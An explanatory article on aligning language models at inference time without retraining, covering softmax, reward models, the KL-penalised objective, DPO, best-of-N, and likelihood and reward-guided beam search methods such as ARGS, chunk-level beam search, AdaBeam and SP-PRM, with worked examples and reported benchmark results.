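# Beam search and linear alignment as ways to align language models without retraining

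## How a language model chooses words, and how it can be aligned without retraining

A large language model is a program that continues text. Aligning one means changing its behaviour so that its answers fit what people want, such as helpfulness, harmlessness or brevity. Developers usually do this by further training, which changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Other techniques leave the weights unchanged and intervene while the model writes. Two of these, beam search and linear alignment, often serve as baselines in research on the subject. Beam search extends several partial answers at once and drops the weaker ones as it goes. Linear alignment amplifies the effect that an instruction such as "be concise" has on each word choice. A newer method, test-time preference optimisation (TPO), has the model criticise and rewrite whole answers.

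### From scores to words

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, give "learning" as an example: it can be a single token, though more often "learn" and "-ing" are separate ones. The vocabulary of Llama 3, a family of open models from Meta, holds about 128,000 tokens. At every step the model computes a raw score, the logit, for each of them. The softmax function then turns the logits (z) into probabilities that add up to one:

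probability of token i = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose a model has written "Dear Professor, I am" and only three tokens can come next: "sorry" with a logit of 2, "writing" with 1 and "busy" with 0. The exponentials of the logits are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so the probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. Greedy choice always takes the most probable token, here "sorry". Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so about one letter in four would continue with "writing". Every logit is divided by the temperature before the softmax, and a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "sorry" to 87%.

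The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to all three would change nothing. Adding 1 to the logit of "writing" alone would make it as likely as "sorry", at 47% each. Linear alignment steers a model by changing some logits relative to others.

The chosen token is added to the text, and the model computes logits for the next position. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it. This product shrinks quickly (a hundred tokens at 0.9 each give about 0.00003), so programs usually add the logarithms of the probabilities instead. Researchers use the reinforcement learning term "policy" for the model when they treat it as a rule that gives a probability to every possible next token, and hence to every possible answer.

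### Reward models

A probable answer is not always a good one, because pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text, exposes it to writing of every quality. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, point out that a model should learn about a misconception that half of all people hold, but should not repeat it in half of its answers on the subject. The usual way to tell good answers from bad is to use a reward model, a second model that takes a question and an answer and returns a single number estimating how much people would like the answer.

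Its training data are pairs of answers, each marked with the one a judge preferred. In an example from Zeng and colleagues, a student asks how to reply to a professor's email about a late assignment. The better answer suggests a polite apology, an explanation and a new deadline. The worse one begins "Just say you were busy". Lambert (2025) explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that such data are appealing because people find it far easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one.

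The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects these choices to scores. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two answers to the same question, then

probability that a judge prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% probability of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the probability for the higher-scoring response to 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average negative logarithm of their probabilities.

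Developers commonly build a reward model from a language model by adding a small layer that computes a single number from the model's internal state at the last token of the answer. The score therefore applies to a finished text, which makes it awkward to use in beam search, where unfinished texts have to be ranked. Scores are also purely relative, since adding the same constant to every reward leaves the predicted choices unchanged, and the preferred answer in a pair may only be the less bad of two wrong ones. Lambert sees a deeper limit: a reward model at best reduces complex preferences to one number, and those preferences change over time.

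### The usual objective and its exact solution

One could try to push the expected reward as high as it will go. The usual objective instead charges a price for moving away from the original policy. With π₀ for the original policy and π for the new one, the aim is to maximise

expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. One can estimate it by sampling answers from the new policy, dividing each answer's probability under the new policy by its probability under the original, and averaging the logarithms of those ratios. The divergence is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. The positive number β sets the penalty per unit of divergence.

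Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. A reward model is accurate only on text similar to what it saw in training, so a policy that strays too far from such text can earn high but unreliable scores. Without the penalty, the policy may also collapse onto a single high-scoring answer. Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *InfAlign*, add that the penalty helps preserve the original model's core abilities.

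This objective has an exact solution. For a question x and an answer y, the best policy is

πᵣ(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The formula multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(reward/β), then divides by Z(x), the sum of these products over all possible answers, so that the new probabilities add up to one. The proof solves the formula for the reward and substitutes the result into the objective, which becomes β × log Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ πᵣ). The first term does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is largest when the divergence is zero, which is when π equals πᵣ.

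Take the student's question again, and suppose the model has only three possible answers:

| Answer | Reward | Original probability | Optimum at β = 5 | Optimum at β = 1 | Optimum at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say you were busy | 0 | 60% | 54% | 28% | 7% |
| One-line apology | 1 | 30% | 33% | 38% | 27% |
| Apology, reason and new deadline | 2 | 10% | 13% | 34% | 66% |

At β = 1, the optimal policy has an average reward of 1.06 and a divergence penalty of 0.30, for a net of 0.77 when calculated from unrounded values. The original policy has an average reward of 0.5 and no penalty. A policy that always gave the best answer would have a reward of 2 but a penalty of 2.30, for a net of −0.30. The formula can only redistribute probability among answers the original model could have given, so an answer with an original probability of zero stays at zero whatever its reward.

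The sum Z(x) is infeasible to compute for real answers. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows more than 10⁵¹⁰ different texts of a hundred tokens, and Z(x) includes texts of every length. Even estimating it takes a lot of computation, as Rafailov and colleagues note, so practical methods try to approximate the optimum or avoid Z(x).

### Two routes to the optimum

Retraining moves the weights. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model writes answers, a reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more probable, with the KL penalty as a brake. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, starts from the closed form and solves it for the reward:

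r(x, y) = β × log(πᵣ(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + β × log Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same question, so the term with Z(x) cancels. The resulting loss function trains the policy directly on pairs of answers, without a separate reward model. Both RLHF and DPO produce new weights, and ordinary sampling from the retrained model approximates the optimum.

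Inference-time methods approximate this optimum during generation, without changing the weights. Gao, Ge and colleagues (2024) argue in *Linear Alignment* that people only see the text a policy produces, so the real purpose of RLHF is to control that text. The closed form suggests a way to do this. Taking logarithms turns its multiplication into addition, so the optimum adds reward/β to the log-probability of each answer and then rescales. A method that can estimate a suitable adjustment for each candidate token can add it to that token's logit. Another option is to search several answers for one with a high reward.

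The two routes can be combined. Balashankar and colleagues observe that developers rarely use an aligned model with plain sampling and usually add an inference-time procedure.

### Preference prompts and best-of-N

The simplest such procedure is a preference prompt, an instruction added to the question that states how the answer should be. It works because the model computes its logits from all the text it is given, including the instruction. The effect can be small. In *Amulet*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025) tested four open models of seven or eight billion parameters on four sets of questions, with and without preference prompts, and had a reward model score how well the answers followed the instruction. A request for concise answers raised the average score of Qwen2-7B from 0.41 to 0.47 and that of Llama-3.1-8B from 0.38 to 0.42. A request for creative answers raised each model's average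 by only 0.01. On the much smaller Llama-3.2-1B, which they tested on one of the question sets, all four reported preference prompts slightly lowered the score. These scores come from an automatic judge and cover models from 2023 and 2024, but they show why researchers looked for ways to strengthen the effect of the same instruction.

Best-of-N sampling needs a reward model instead of an instruction. The model writes N complete answers, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. In the example with three answers, best-of-4 would return the full apology 34% of the time, the one-line apology 53% and the curt reply 13%. This distribution leans towards high rewards much as the optimum at β = 1 does. N takes the place of β in controlling the reward's influence, which is zero at N = 1 and grows with N. The two distributions still differ because best-of-N uses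 only the order of the scores, so a lead of 0.1 counts as much as a lead of 10.

Balashankar and colleagues call best-of-N the dominant approach to scaling up computation at inference time, and Lambert says the "Pro" tiers of chat products often use related techniques. Best-of-N is wasteful because the model writes N answers for every one it delivers, which Gao and colleagues consider a serious obstacle to practical use. It also can't improve the answers if all N are bad, since it selects only after they are complete. Beam search selects earlier, while the model is still writing the answers.

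### Why anyone avoids retraining

*A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2025) notes that an expert and a beginner may want different answers to the same question, and that one person may want different things at different times. Zhang and colleagues add that preferences also change with culture, community and context, and argue that collecting data and retuning the model for each change would cost too much. Training towards average preferences also suits some readers poorly. Lambert attributes the wordiness of many RLHF models to raters liking longer answers on average, but some readers want only two lines.

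Lambert estimates that good human preference data costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, or millions. To show how much computing is needed, he cites the developers' account of Olmo 3, an open model with 32 billion parameters. For supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, the developers tried four learning rates, each on 256 graphics processors (GPUs) for 36 hours, for a total of almost 37,000 GPU-hours. A round of DPO took about 18 hours, with 64 GPUs per job. The developers later continued their best reinforcement learning run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs, but that run rewarded answers that a computer can check, so it doesn't show how much computing preference tuning alone requires.

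Retraining can be made easier. Lambert reports that many new projects use AI judgements or existing reward models instead of human data, and DPO is far simpler to run than reinforcement learning. Xie and colleagues describe adding a small set of parameters for each user to a shared model, though a single user seldom supplies enough feedback to train them well. Retraining also takes computation once, whereas an inference-time method can add computation to every answer. The case for leaving the weights alone is therefore strongest for a preference specific to one person or occasion, while retraining is easier to justify for a standard that all users share, such as refusing to help with violence.

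### What "tuning-free" can mean

Researchers use "tuning-free" and "training-free" for methods with different requirements. The label may mean only that the main model's weights stay unchanged. It may also rule out a trained helper, such as a reward model. In its strictest sense, it means that the method uses no preference data, not even to build a helper beforehand.

| Method | Main model unchanged | No trained helper model | No preference data |
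|---|---|---|---|
| Preference prompt | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Best-of-N | Yes | No | No |
| Beam search ranked by probability | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Beam search ranked by a reward model | Yes | No | No |
| Linear alignment | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| TPO | Yes | No | No |

In the conference slides for *Amulet*, Zhang lists beam search and linear alignment as efficient tuning-free methods, and puts best-of-N under "assisted inference", the heading for methods that rely on a trained helper. By that criterion, beam search also belongs under assisted inference when a reward model ranks its candidates.

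Linear alignment meets all three conditions, with a qualification. Gao and colleagues describe it as free of training, data collection and external supervision, but they also say that its success depends partly on how well the model already understands preference prompts. They started with Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B-Instruct because both follow instructions well, an ability the models gained from earlier fine-tuning. The method therefore needs no new preference data, but it relies on training that others have already done.

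*Test-Time Preference Optimization* (TPO; Li, Hu and colleagues, 2025) meets only the condition about the main model. It keeps that model's parameters fixed but uses a separately trained reward model to score every new batch of answers. Users can download an existing reward model instead of training one, but its scores will reflect the preferences of the people or AI systems whose judgements shaped it. A preference prompt, by contrast, expresses the wishes of whoever writes it. A general-purpose reward model may be of little use to someone with unusual wishes unless its scores also depend on the instruction in the question.

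## Beam search ranked by probability and by reward

Researchers use the name "beam search" for two procedures that extend several partial answers step by step and keep only the best few. Likelihood beam search ranks partial answers by the probability the language model gives them, while reward-guided beam search ranks them by a reward signal, alone or combined with probability.

The meaning of "beam search" varies even among papers from the same year. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of ways to turn a model's probabilities into text, define it by likelihood. In *Adaptive Parallel Monte Carlo Tree Search for Efficient Test-time Compute Scaling* (2026), it means extending partial solutions and ranking them with an external verifier. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective* (2024) also uses the term for a reward-guided search, in which a process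 reward model scores the steps of a solution. The 16-beam baseline in the Amulet study appears to use likelihood, since Zhang and colleagues describe it as a decoding strategy and mention no reward model. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) covers both meanings with a definition that lets any function score the partial answers.

### Likelihood beam search

The beam width, W, is the number of partial answers the program keeps. The algorithm dates from 1976, according to *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), and runs as follows:

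1. Start with the question and an empty answer.
2. For each partial answer in the beam, have the language model compute the probability of every possible next token.
3. Add the logarithm of each token's probability to the score of the partial answer it would extend.
4. Keep the W extensions with the highest scores, whichever partial answers they come from, and go back to step 2.

For a partial answer s and a next token v, the rule is

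score(s followed by v) = score(s) + log P(v | question, s)

Beam search scores each partial answer by the logarithm of its probability. For each one, a program only needs to consider the W most probable next tokens, where W is the beam width, because any other token would rank below W extensions of the same partial answer. That leaves W × W candidates, as *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (2026) describes. At a width of 16 there are 256 candidates, instead of the roughly two million that a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens would give. At a width of 1, beam search is the same as greedy choice.

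An answer is finished when the model adds a token that marks the end. *What Do You Get When You Cross Beam Search with Nucleus Sampling?* (2021) describes a version in which a finished answer stays in the beam as long as its score is among the W best. The search stops when every answer in the beam is finished or the search reaches a length limit.

Ranking by summed log-probability favors short answers, because each further token lowers the sum. Ten tokens with a probability of 80% each score −2.2 in total, and thirty tokens with a probability of 90% each score −3.2, so the shorter text ranks higher even though each of its tokens is less probable. A common correction divides the score by the number of tokens raised to a power, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts between 0.6 and 1. With a power of 1, the scores become −0.22 and −0.11, and the longer text ranks higher.

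Suppose a model is answering the professor from the earlier example. It has written "Dear Professor," and will add an opening and an ending, each treated as one step for simplicity. The table also lists an imaginary reward model's scores, which likelihood beam search ignores.

| Opening | Probability of opening | Reward of opening | Ending | Probability of answer | Reward of answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
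| I am sorry | 45% | 0.9 | for the delay. | 27% | 1.0 |
| I am sorry | 45% | 0.9 | and it will not happen again. | 18% | 1.2 |
| I was busy | 35% | 0.2 | this week. | 31.5% | 0.1 |
| I was busy | 35% | 0.2 | and need more time. | 3.5% | 0.3 |
| I missed the deadline | 20% | 0.7 | because I was ill. May I send it on Friday? | 12% | 2.0 |
| I missed the deadline | 20% | 0.7 | by two days. | 8% | 0.4 |

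With a width of 2, likelihood beam search keeps "I am sorry" (−0.80) and "I was busy" (−1.05) and drops "I missed the deadline" (−1.61). It then compares the four endings of the two remaining openings and returns "I was busy this week", which has the highest total, −1.16. Greedy choice would have returned "I am sorry for the delay", with a total of −1.31. The beam search answer is more probable, but it has the lowest reward of all six answers.

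### Why the most probable answer can be a poor one

A good answer can usually be worded in many ways, and its probability is split among them. Suppose a preference prompt asks for politeness, and the model then gives polite replies a total probability of 80%, spread evenly over a hundred wordings, so that each has a probability of 0.8%. If one curt stock reply has a probability of 2%, it is the most probable single text. Ordinary sampling would produce a polite reply 80% of the time, but a perfect search for the most probable text would always return the curt one. Likelihood beam search can therefore return a curt reply even when the preference prompt has made most of the model's replies polite.

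Even a well-trained model can have this problem. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, imagine a model that has perfectly learned its training data, where some of the examples are noise drawn from ten bad texts. If a sentence has 20 good translations, a bad text becomes the most probable output only when noise makes up more than a third of the data. If a scientific paper has 2¹⁰⁰ possible good abstracts, a noise share of about 8 × 10⁻³⁰ is enough. Less noise is therefore needed to cause the problem when the request is more open-ended. This fits the survey by Wang and colleagues, who consider beam search well suited to translation and summarisation, where output length is fairly predictable, and less suited to dialogue and stories.

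Yoshida and colleagues also used exact search to find real models' most probable responses to 1,000 instructions. For LLaMA-7B, a model without instruction training, the most probable response was empty in 70.7% of cases. For Alpaca and Guanaco, two versions of LLaMA fine-tuned to follow instructions, it was empty in 16% and 7.7% of cases, and the instructions that led to empty responses were generally more open-ended. Beam search with a small width often misses these empty responses, so a more thorough search can make the text worse. *If beam search is the answer, what was the question?* (2020) calls this the "beam search curse" and notes that many researchers attribute it to a bias towards short sentences, while others blame the models' architecture or training.

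Yoshida and colleagues found that when they fixed the length of the output, the most probable translations and story continuations were nearly always fluent, as long as there was room for a full sentence. They therefore do not conclude that high probability is a bad guide. They could find the exact most probable output only for lengths of up to 12 tokens. Their result suggests that a few specific kinds of bad output cause much of the trouble, and that a search can do well once those are excluded. A preference prompt changes the probabilities of outputs but does not exclude any of them.

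Preference training doesn't make probability equal to reward either. Under the optimal policy from the previous section, an answer's probability depends on both its original probability and its reward, so the most probable answer has the best combination of the two. At β = 1, that was the one-line apology, although the full apology had twice the reward. *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models* (Tan, Valvoda and colleagues, 2024) proves a related result for large samples of text from an aligned model. The average log-probability under the original model plus the average reward/β is nearly constant from sample to sample, so a sample with a higher average reward tends to be less probable under the original model.

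In *Weak-to-Strong Search*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested likelihood beam search on four Llama chat models. They used AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4-turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with its own. Depending on the model, beam search changed the length-corrected win rate by between −1.0 and +0.5 percentage points. On all four models, two separate reward models scored beam search's answers lower on average than those from ordinary sampling.

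### Adding a reward at the end

The simplest way to use a reward is to run beam search unchanged and pick the finished answer that a reward model scores highest. In the example, likelihood beam search of width 2 ends with "I was busy this week" and "I am sorry for the delay", and the reward model would score the apology higher. This method can't return the request for a new date, because the search dropped its opening in the first step.

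He, Cheng and colleagues (2026) analyse this mixed form in *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning*. They assume the program can't read the model's probabilities and has to estimate them by drawing N sample tokens after each partial answer. Beam search can then have an exponential advantage over best-of-N. For example, if the right token has a probability of one half at each of 20 steps, only about one sample in a million contains the full answer, but a step-by-step search only has to find one fairly common token at a time.

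Rare tokens spoil this if they turn up by chance and crowd the right partial answer out of the beam. He et al. construct a case in which the right token has a probability of 2% or less at every step. At 2%, a search that draws up to 156 samples per partial answer loses the right answer at least half the time. The number of samples needed in such cases grows with the square of 1/probability. They address this by ignoring tokens whose estimated probability falls below a threshold, so that the number of samples grows almost linearly with 1/probability.

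The guarantee for this remedy requires the strong assumption that, at every step, the right partial answer is more probable than any rival of the same length by a minimum margin. If that held and the program could read the exact probabilities, greedy choice would find the right answer too. He and colleagues prove that the assumption is needed by giving a case in which a search of width 1 loses the best answer at least three times out of four, however many samples it draws. The assumption may be reasonable for a mathematics problem the model can nearly solve, but it is much less plausible for preferences, and it fails at the first step in the example above.

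### ARGS: a reward for every token

To rescue improbable but promising openings, the reward has to influence the search before the answer is complete. Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, short for "alignment as reward-guided search", add it to the score of each candidate token:

score(v) = log P(v | text so far) + w × r(text so far, followed by v)

The weight w sets the influence of the reward model r. At each step the program takes the most probable tokens, usually ten, and appends each one separately to the text. The reward model scores the resulting texts, and the program keeps the token with the highest combined score. Using the token's logit instead of its log-probability would give the same choice, since the two differ by the same amount for every candidate. The program keeps only one text, so ARGS is a reward-guided search of width 1, and with w = 0 it is greedy decoding.

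The rule resembles the optimal policy, with w in place of 1/β. But the optimal policy uses the reward of a complete answer, while ARGS uses the reward model's score for an unfinished one, which can be misleading.

Khanov and colleagues tested ARGS on a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model that they had fine-tuned on helpful and harmless dialogues. ARGS raised the average reward by 19.56% over greedy choice, but the same reward model guided the search and scored the answers, so an improvement was to be expected. GPT-4, a more independent judge, rated the ARGS answer at least as good as the greedy one on 64.33% of 300 prompts. As the weight w increased, the average reward rose up to a point and then fell, and at high weights the answers also became less relevant to the prompt. Considering forty tokens instead of ten made little difference.

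Khanov and colleagues also compared ARGS with preference training on OPT-1.3B, a small model from Meta. ARGS reached an average reward of 5.98, against 5.88 after reinforcement learning and 5.65 after DPO. The comparison with DPO is less fair, because DPO doesn't use the reward model that supplied the scores.

In the example tree, ARGS with a weight of 1.5 chooses "I am sorry" and then "for the delay". With a weight above about 2, it ends with the promise that it will not happen again. It doesn't reach the request for a new date at any weight, because "I missed the deadline" has a lower probability and a lower reward than "I am sorry".

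### What a wider beam adds

The search can also ignore probability and rank every opening and answer by reward alone. With a width of 1, it keeps "I am sorry", which has the best opening reward, and returns the better of its two endings. With a width of 2, it also keeps "I missed the deadline". One of that opening's endings has a reward of 2.0, the highest in the tree, so the search returns it.

| Procedure | Width | Answer | Probability | Reward |
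|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy choice | 1 | I am sorry for the delay. | 27% | 1.0 |
| Likelihood beam search | 2 | I was busy this week. | 31.5% | 0.1 |
| Likelihood beam search, final choice by reward | 2 | I am sorry for the delay. | 27% | 1.0 |
| Reward-guided search | 1 | I am sorry and it will not happen again. | 18% | 1.2 |
| Reward-guided search | 2 | I missed the deadline because I was ill. May I send it on Friday? | 12% | 2.0 |

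The wider beam helps here because "I missed the deadline" has a middling reward as an opening but leads to the best answer. If the opening with the highest reward had led to the best answer, a width of 1 would have been enough.

### Chunk-level beam search

Running a reward model after every token takes a lot of compute, and a single token usually gives little information about the quality of an answer. Zhou and colleagues' chunk-level beam search therefore selects among partial answers only after every L tokens. For each of the W partial answers in the beam, the language model samples K L-token continuations. The program scores all W × K results and keeps the best W. When all the answers in the beam are complete, it returns the one with the highest score.

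The search is identical to best-of-N when W = 1, K = N and L has no limit. It becomes token-level beam search with a reward as the score when L = 1 and every token in the vocabulary is used as a continuation. Zhou and colleagues use settings between these extremes. Finite chunks let the program drop weak answers early. Sampling only a few continuations keeps the text close to what the original model would write, which partly serves the purpose of the KL penalty.

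Their score doesn't come from an ordinary reward model. It uses two small language models, one from before preference training and one from after it:

score(text) = log P(text | question, tuned model) − log P(text | question, untuned model)

This works because, in the formula behind DPO, an answer's reward equals β times the difference between its optimal and original log-probabilities, plus a term that is the same for every answer to the question. In the previous section's table of three answers, the differences at β = 1 are −0.77, 0.23 and 1.23, which are the rewards 0, 1 and 2, each lowered by 0.77. A stock phrase that has the same probability under both models scores zero, however common it is.

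The difference between the tuned and untuned models' log-probabilities can also score unfinished text, because it is a sum over tokens and can be computed up to any point. In reinforcement learning, the value of an unfinished text is the final reward expected from it, here less the expected future KL penalty. If the tuned model is exactly optimal for some reward, β times the partial sum equals the value at that point minus the value at the start of the answer. An ordinary reward model offers no such guarantee for unfinished text, although real tuned models only approximate the optimum.

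The small models can guide a large one with a different vocabulary, because the program can convert the sampled tokens to text and tokenize that text again for the small models. They can even guide a model behind a commercial interface that doesn't return probabilities. In the main test, Zhou and colleagues used two guides, Zephyr-7B-beta and the version of it from before preference training. The table gives length-corrected win rates against GPT-4-turbo.

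| Model | Ordinary sampling | Likelihood beam search | Best-of-N | Chunk-level beam search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 10.1% | 10.2% | 13.1% | 13.7% |
| Llama-2-70B-chat | 16.2% | 16.0% | 17.6% | 19.1% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 22.9% | 21.9% | 25.4% | 27.2% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 34.4% | 34.9% | 36.6% | 37.9% |

Best-of-N used the same score and the same number of parallel candidates, 16 for the smaller models and 4 for the larger ones. The difference between the last two columns, 0.5 to 1.8 points, is therefore a fair estimate of what early selection adds. Zephyr's own win rate was only 13.2%, so scoring with a weak model helped much stronger models.

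The best width depended on the task. With 16 candidates per step, Zhou and colleagues got the most positive film reviews from W = 1 and K = 16, and the best summaries from W = 8 and K = 2. They suggest that keeping several partial answers helps a summary avoid dead ends. For film reviews, the score partway through already predicted the final score well. Short chunks worked best for reviews, and medium-length chunks for summaries.

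Later tests are less favourable to early selection. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) compared several methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, paired with a strong reward model from 2025. One test measured how often the model completed a harmful answer after an attacker had written its first words. Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the helpfulness of ordinary answers, and MMLU-Pro tested knowledge and reasoning.

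| Method | Successful attacks (lower is better) | Helpfulness rating | MMLU-Pro accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary generation | 54.0% | 8.03 | 44.1% |
| ARGS | 43.1% | 8.12 | 51.4% |
| Chunk-level beam search | 34.9% | 8.39 | 51.2% |
| Best-of-64 | 34.3% | 8.67 | 52.5% |

Both guided searches improved on ordinary generation, but best-of-64 did at least slightly better than either on every measure, possibly because it only needs scores for complete answers, which reward models are trained to score. With a smaller 3-billion-parameter model and a weaker reward model, chunk-level beam search lowered the rate of successful attacks only from 67.8% to 63.5%, and ARGS reduced accuracy on MMLU-Pro from 39.5% to 37.3%.

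*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) reports similarly mixed results for open-ended tasks. A judge model with a list of grading criteria rated each partial answer from 0 to 100 for its potential to become a good one. Raising the number of continuations per step from 4 to 20, and the beam width from 1 to 5, improved the results in every setting. The search beat direct generation in most comparisons, but did worse for Llama-3.1-8B on a set of science questions, especially with the smaller budgets.

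### AdaBeam: a beam that changes width

The searches above use the same width from the first chunk to the last. Quamar, Areeb and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adaptive Blockwise Search* that the opening of an answer often matters most because it shapes the rest. If someone asks how to break into a computer, for example, the answer will begin as either a refusal or a set of instructions, and the later text will mostly continue the same way. The paper's method, AdaBeam, therefore changes the width from block to block.

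If Wᵢ is the width for block i, the model writes Wᵢ continuations of each of the Wᵢ₋₁ partial answers from the block before, and the program keeps the Wᵢ with the highest rewards. The first block starts from the question alone, so all W₁ openings survive it. For blocks of B tokens, the total number of tokens the model writes is

B × (W₁ + W₁ × W₂ + W₂ × W₃ + …)

For an answer of four blocks with 32 tokens each, a constant width of 4 requires 4 + 16 + 16 + 16 = 52 blocks, or 1,664 tokens. Widths of 8, 4, 2 and 1 require 8 + 32 + 8 + 2 = 50 blocks, or 1,600 tokens. With the decreasing widths, the program can compare twice as many openings while generating almost the same number of tokens.

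Quamar and colleagues tested shrinking, constant and growing beam widths with equal budgets on prompts from HH-RLHF, a dataset of dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness. A small reward model guided the search, and GPT-4.1 compared each resulting answer with an ordinary answer from the model that generated it. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 chose the answer from the search.

| Model | Shrinking width | Constant width | Growing width |
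|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82.2% | 78.5% | 75.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 81.6% | 76.1% | 73.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 78.6% | 76.9% | 73.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | 86.4% | 83.2% | 77.7% |

The order is the same for all four models. The shrinking width beats the constant one by about 2 to 5 points, which is a modest lead because the standard error of a win rate near 80% is about 2 points with the 300 prompts used in the main experiments. It beats the growing width more clearly, by about 5 to 9 points. GPT-4.1 was told to judge only how harmless the answers were, so a refusal could win even where a useful answer would have been better.

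Two measurements on 50 prompts help explain the pattern. The variance of rewards among candidates fell by nearly 46% from the first block to the second, and by more than 75% by the fourth, so choosing well could raise the reward most at the start. The reward after the first block had a correlation of only 0.51 with the final reward, compared with 0.97 after three blocks. A wide beam at the start therefore keeps more candidate openings while the scores are least reliable.

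Quamar and colleagues also varied the number of candidates per block in a search of width 1, and the best schedule depended on the model. On school mathematics problems, Llama-3.1-8B had a win rate of 83.3% when the number halved from block to block and 75.3% when it stayed constant. DeepSeek-7B and Pythia-6.9B, which were much weaker at these problems, did slightly better when the number grew. They expect that later blocks may also benefit from more candidates in a story with a plot twist, or in a program whose last line returns the result.

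## Why reward-guided search can choose worse answers

Reward-guided search never returns to a partial answer it has dropped, so one misleading score can remove what would have become the best answer. A reward model that compares finished texts well may therefore still guide a search badly.

### Scores for unfinished answers

Most reward models learn only from complete answers, so their scores for unfinished answers can be misleading. *From Outcomes to Processes* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2025) calls these outcome reward models, as opposed to process reward models, which are trained to score unfinished answers.

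The paper describes a property, score consistency, that would make guided search reliable. It requires that whenever complete answer A scores at least as high as complete answer B, the first t tokens of A also score at least as high as the first t tokens of B, for every t. The best answer would then have the highest score at every step, so even a search of width 1 would find it, as long as the right continuation was always among the candidates.

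Xie and colleagues tested how close existing reward models come to this. They took pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, cut both answers to the same length, and checked whether the start of the preferred answer still scored higher. It did in 57% of pairs after 5 tokens and 60% after 50 tokens, while guessing at random would give 50%.

Reward-guided search can choose worse answers partly because of bad scoring, but also because the first five tokens often contain nothing that separates a good answer from a bad one. When GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 judged the openings in place of humans, their judgements matched the ranking of the complete answers in fewer than 45% of cases at 5 tokens and fewer than 65% at 50. Even a capable judge would therefore make many mistakes early on, which is a reason to keep several openings, as AdaBeam does.

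The paper's remedy, SP-PRM, turns an outcome reward model into a process reward model without new human judgements:

1. Take two answers to the same question, one of which people preferred.
2. Cut both at the same random length, and repeat this for several lengths.
3. Have a second, stronger reward model score the two openings, and discard the pair if the opening of the preferred answer does not score higher.
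4. Train on the remaining pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss, giving more weight to pairs with a large gap between the second model's scores.

The weight is 1 divided by the entropy (a measure of uncertainty) of the second model's judgement. A gap of 2 points gives a weight of 2.7, and a gap of 0.2 points gives 1.5. Without the second model, training would reward any fragment that happened to come from a good answer. When Xie and colleagues left that model out, the search produced a scrambled egg recipe that ended "Stir stir stir. Serve serve serve."

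The table shows how often GPT-4 rated the result at least as good as an ordinary answer from the same model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

| Method | Original reward model | SP-PRM | SP-PRM without the second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARGS | 52.7% | 55.3% | 47.7% |
| Token-level beam search | 59.0% | 61.3% | 57.3% |
| Chunk-level beam search | 66.0% | 70.3% | 62.0% |
| Best-of-16 | 67.3% | 71.3% | 65.0% |
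| Best-of-64 | 70.3% | 75.0% | 66.0% |

SP-PRM improves every method, but best-of-64, which never scores an unfinished answer, gains as much as chunk-level beam search. Better partial scores therefore can't explain the whole improvement. Some of it may come from extra training on HH-RLHF, which also supplied the test prompts. At 50 tokens, the trained models still agreed with the final ranking in only about 65% of pairs. On school mathematics problems, ARGS lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.2-1B from 54.0% to 45.5%, and SP-PRM raised it only to 52.5%.

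Small errors in the scores can also add up over a long answer. In an example from *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, a model picks the tokens a, b and c with equal probability, and the only requirement is to avoid c. A program samples each token in proportion to its probability times its score, so with correct scores it would write a and b equally often. Suppose the score is 10% too high whenever the latest token is a. The share of a then rises from 50% to 52.4%, which would be hard to notice in a short text. But a text of 10,000 tokens would contain on average 238 more a's than under correct sampling. That is nearly five standard deviations, so correct sampling would hardly ever produce most of these texts.

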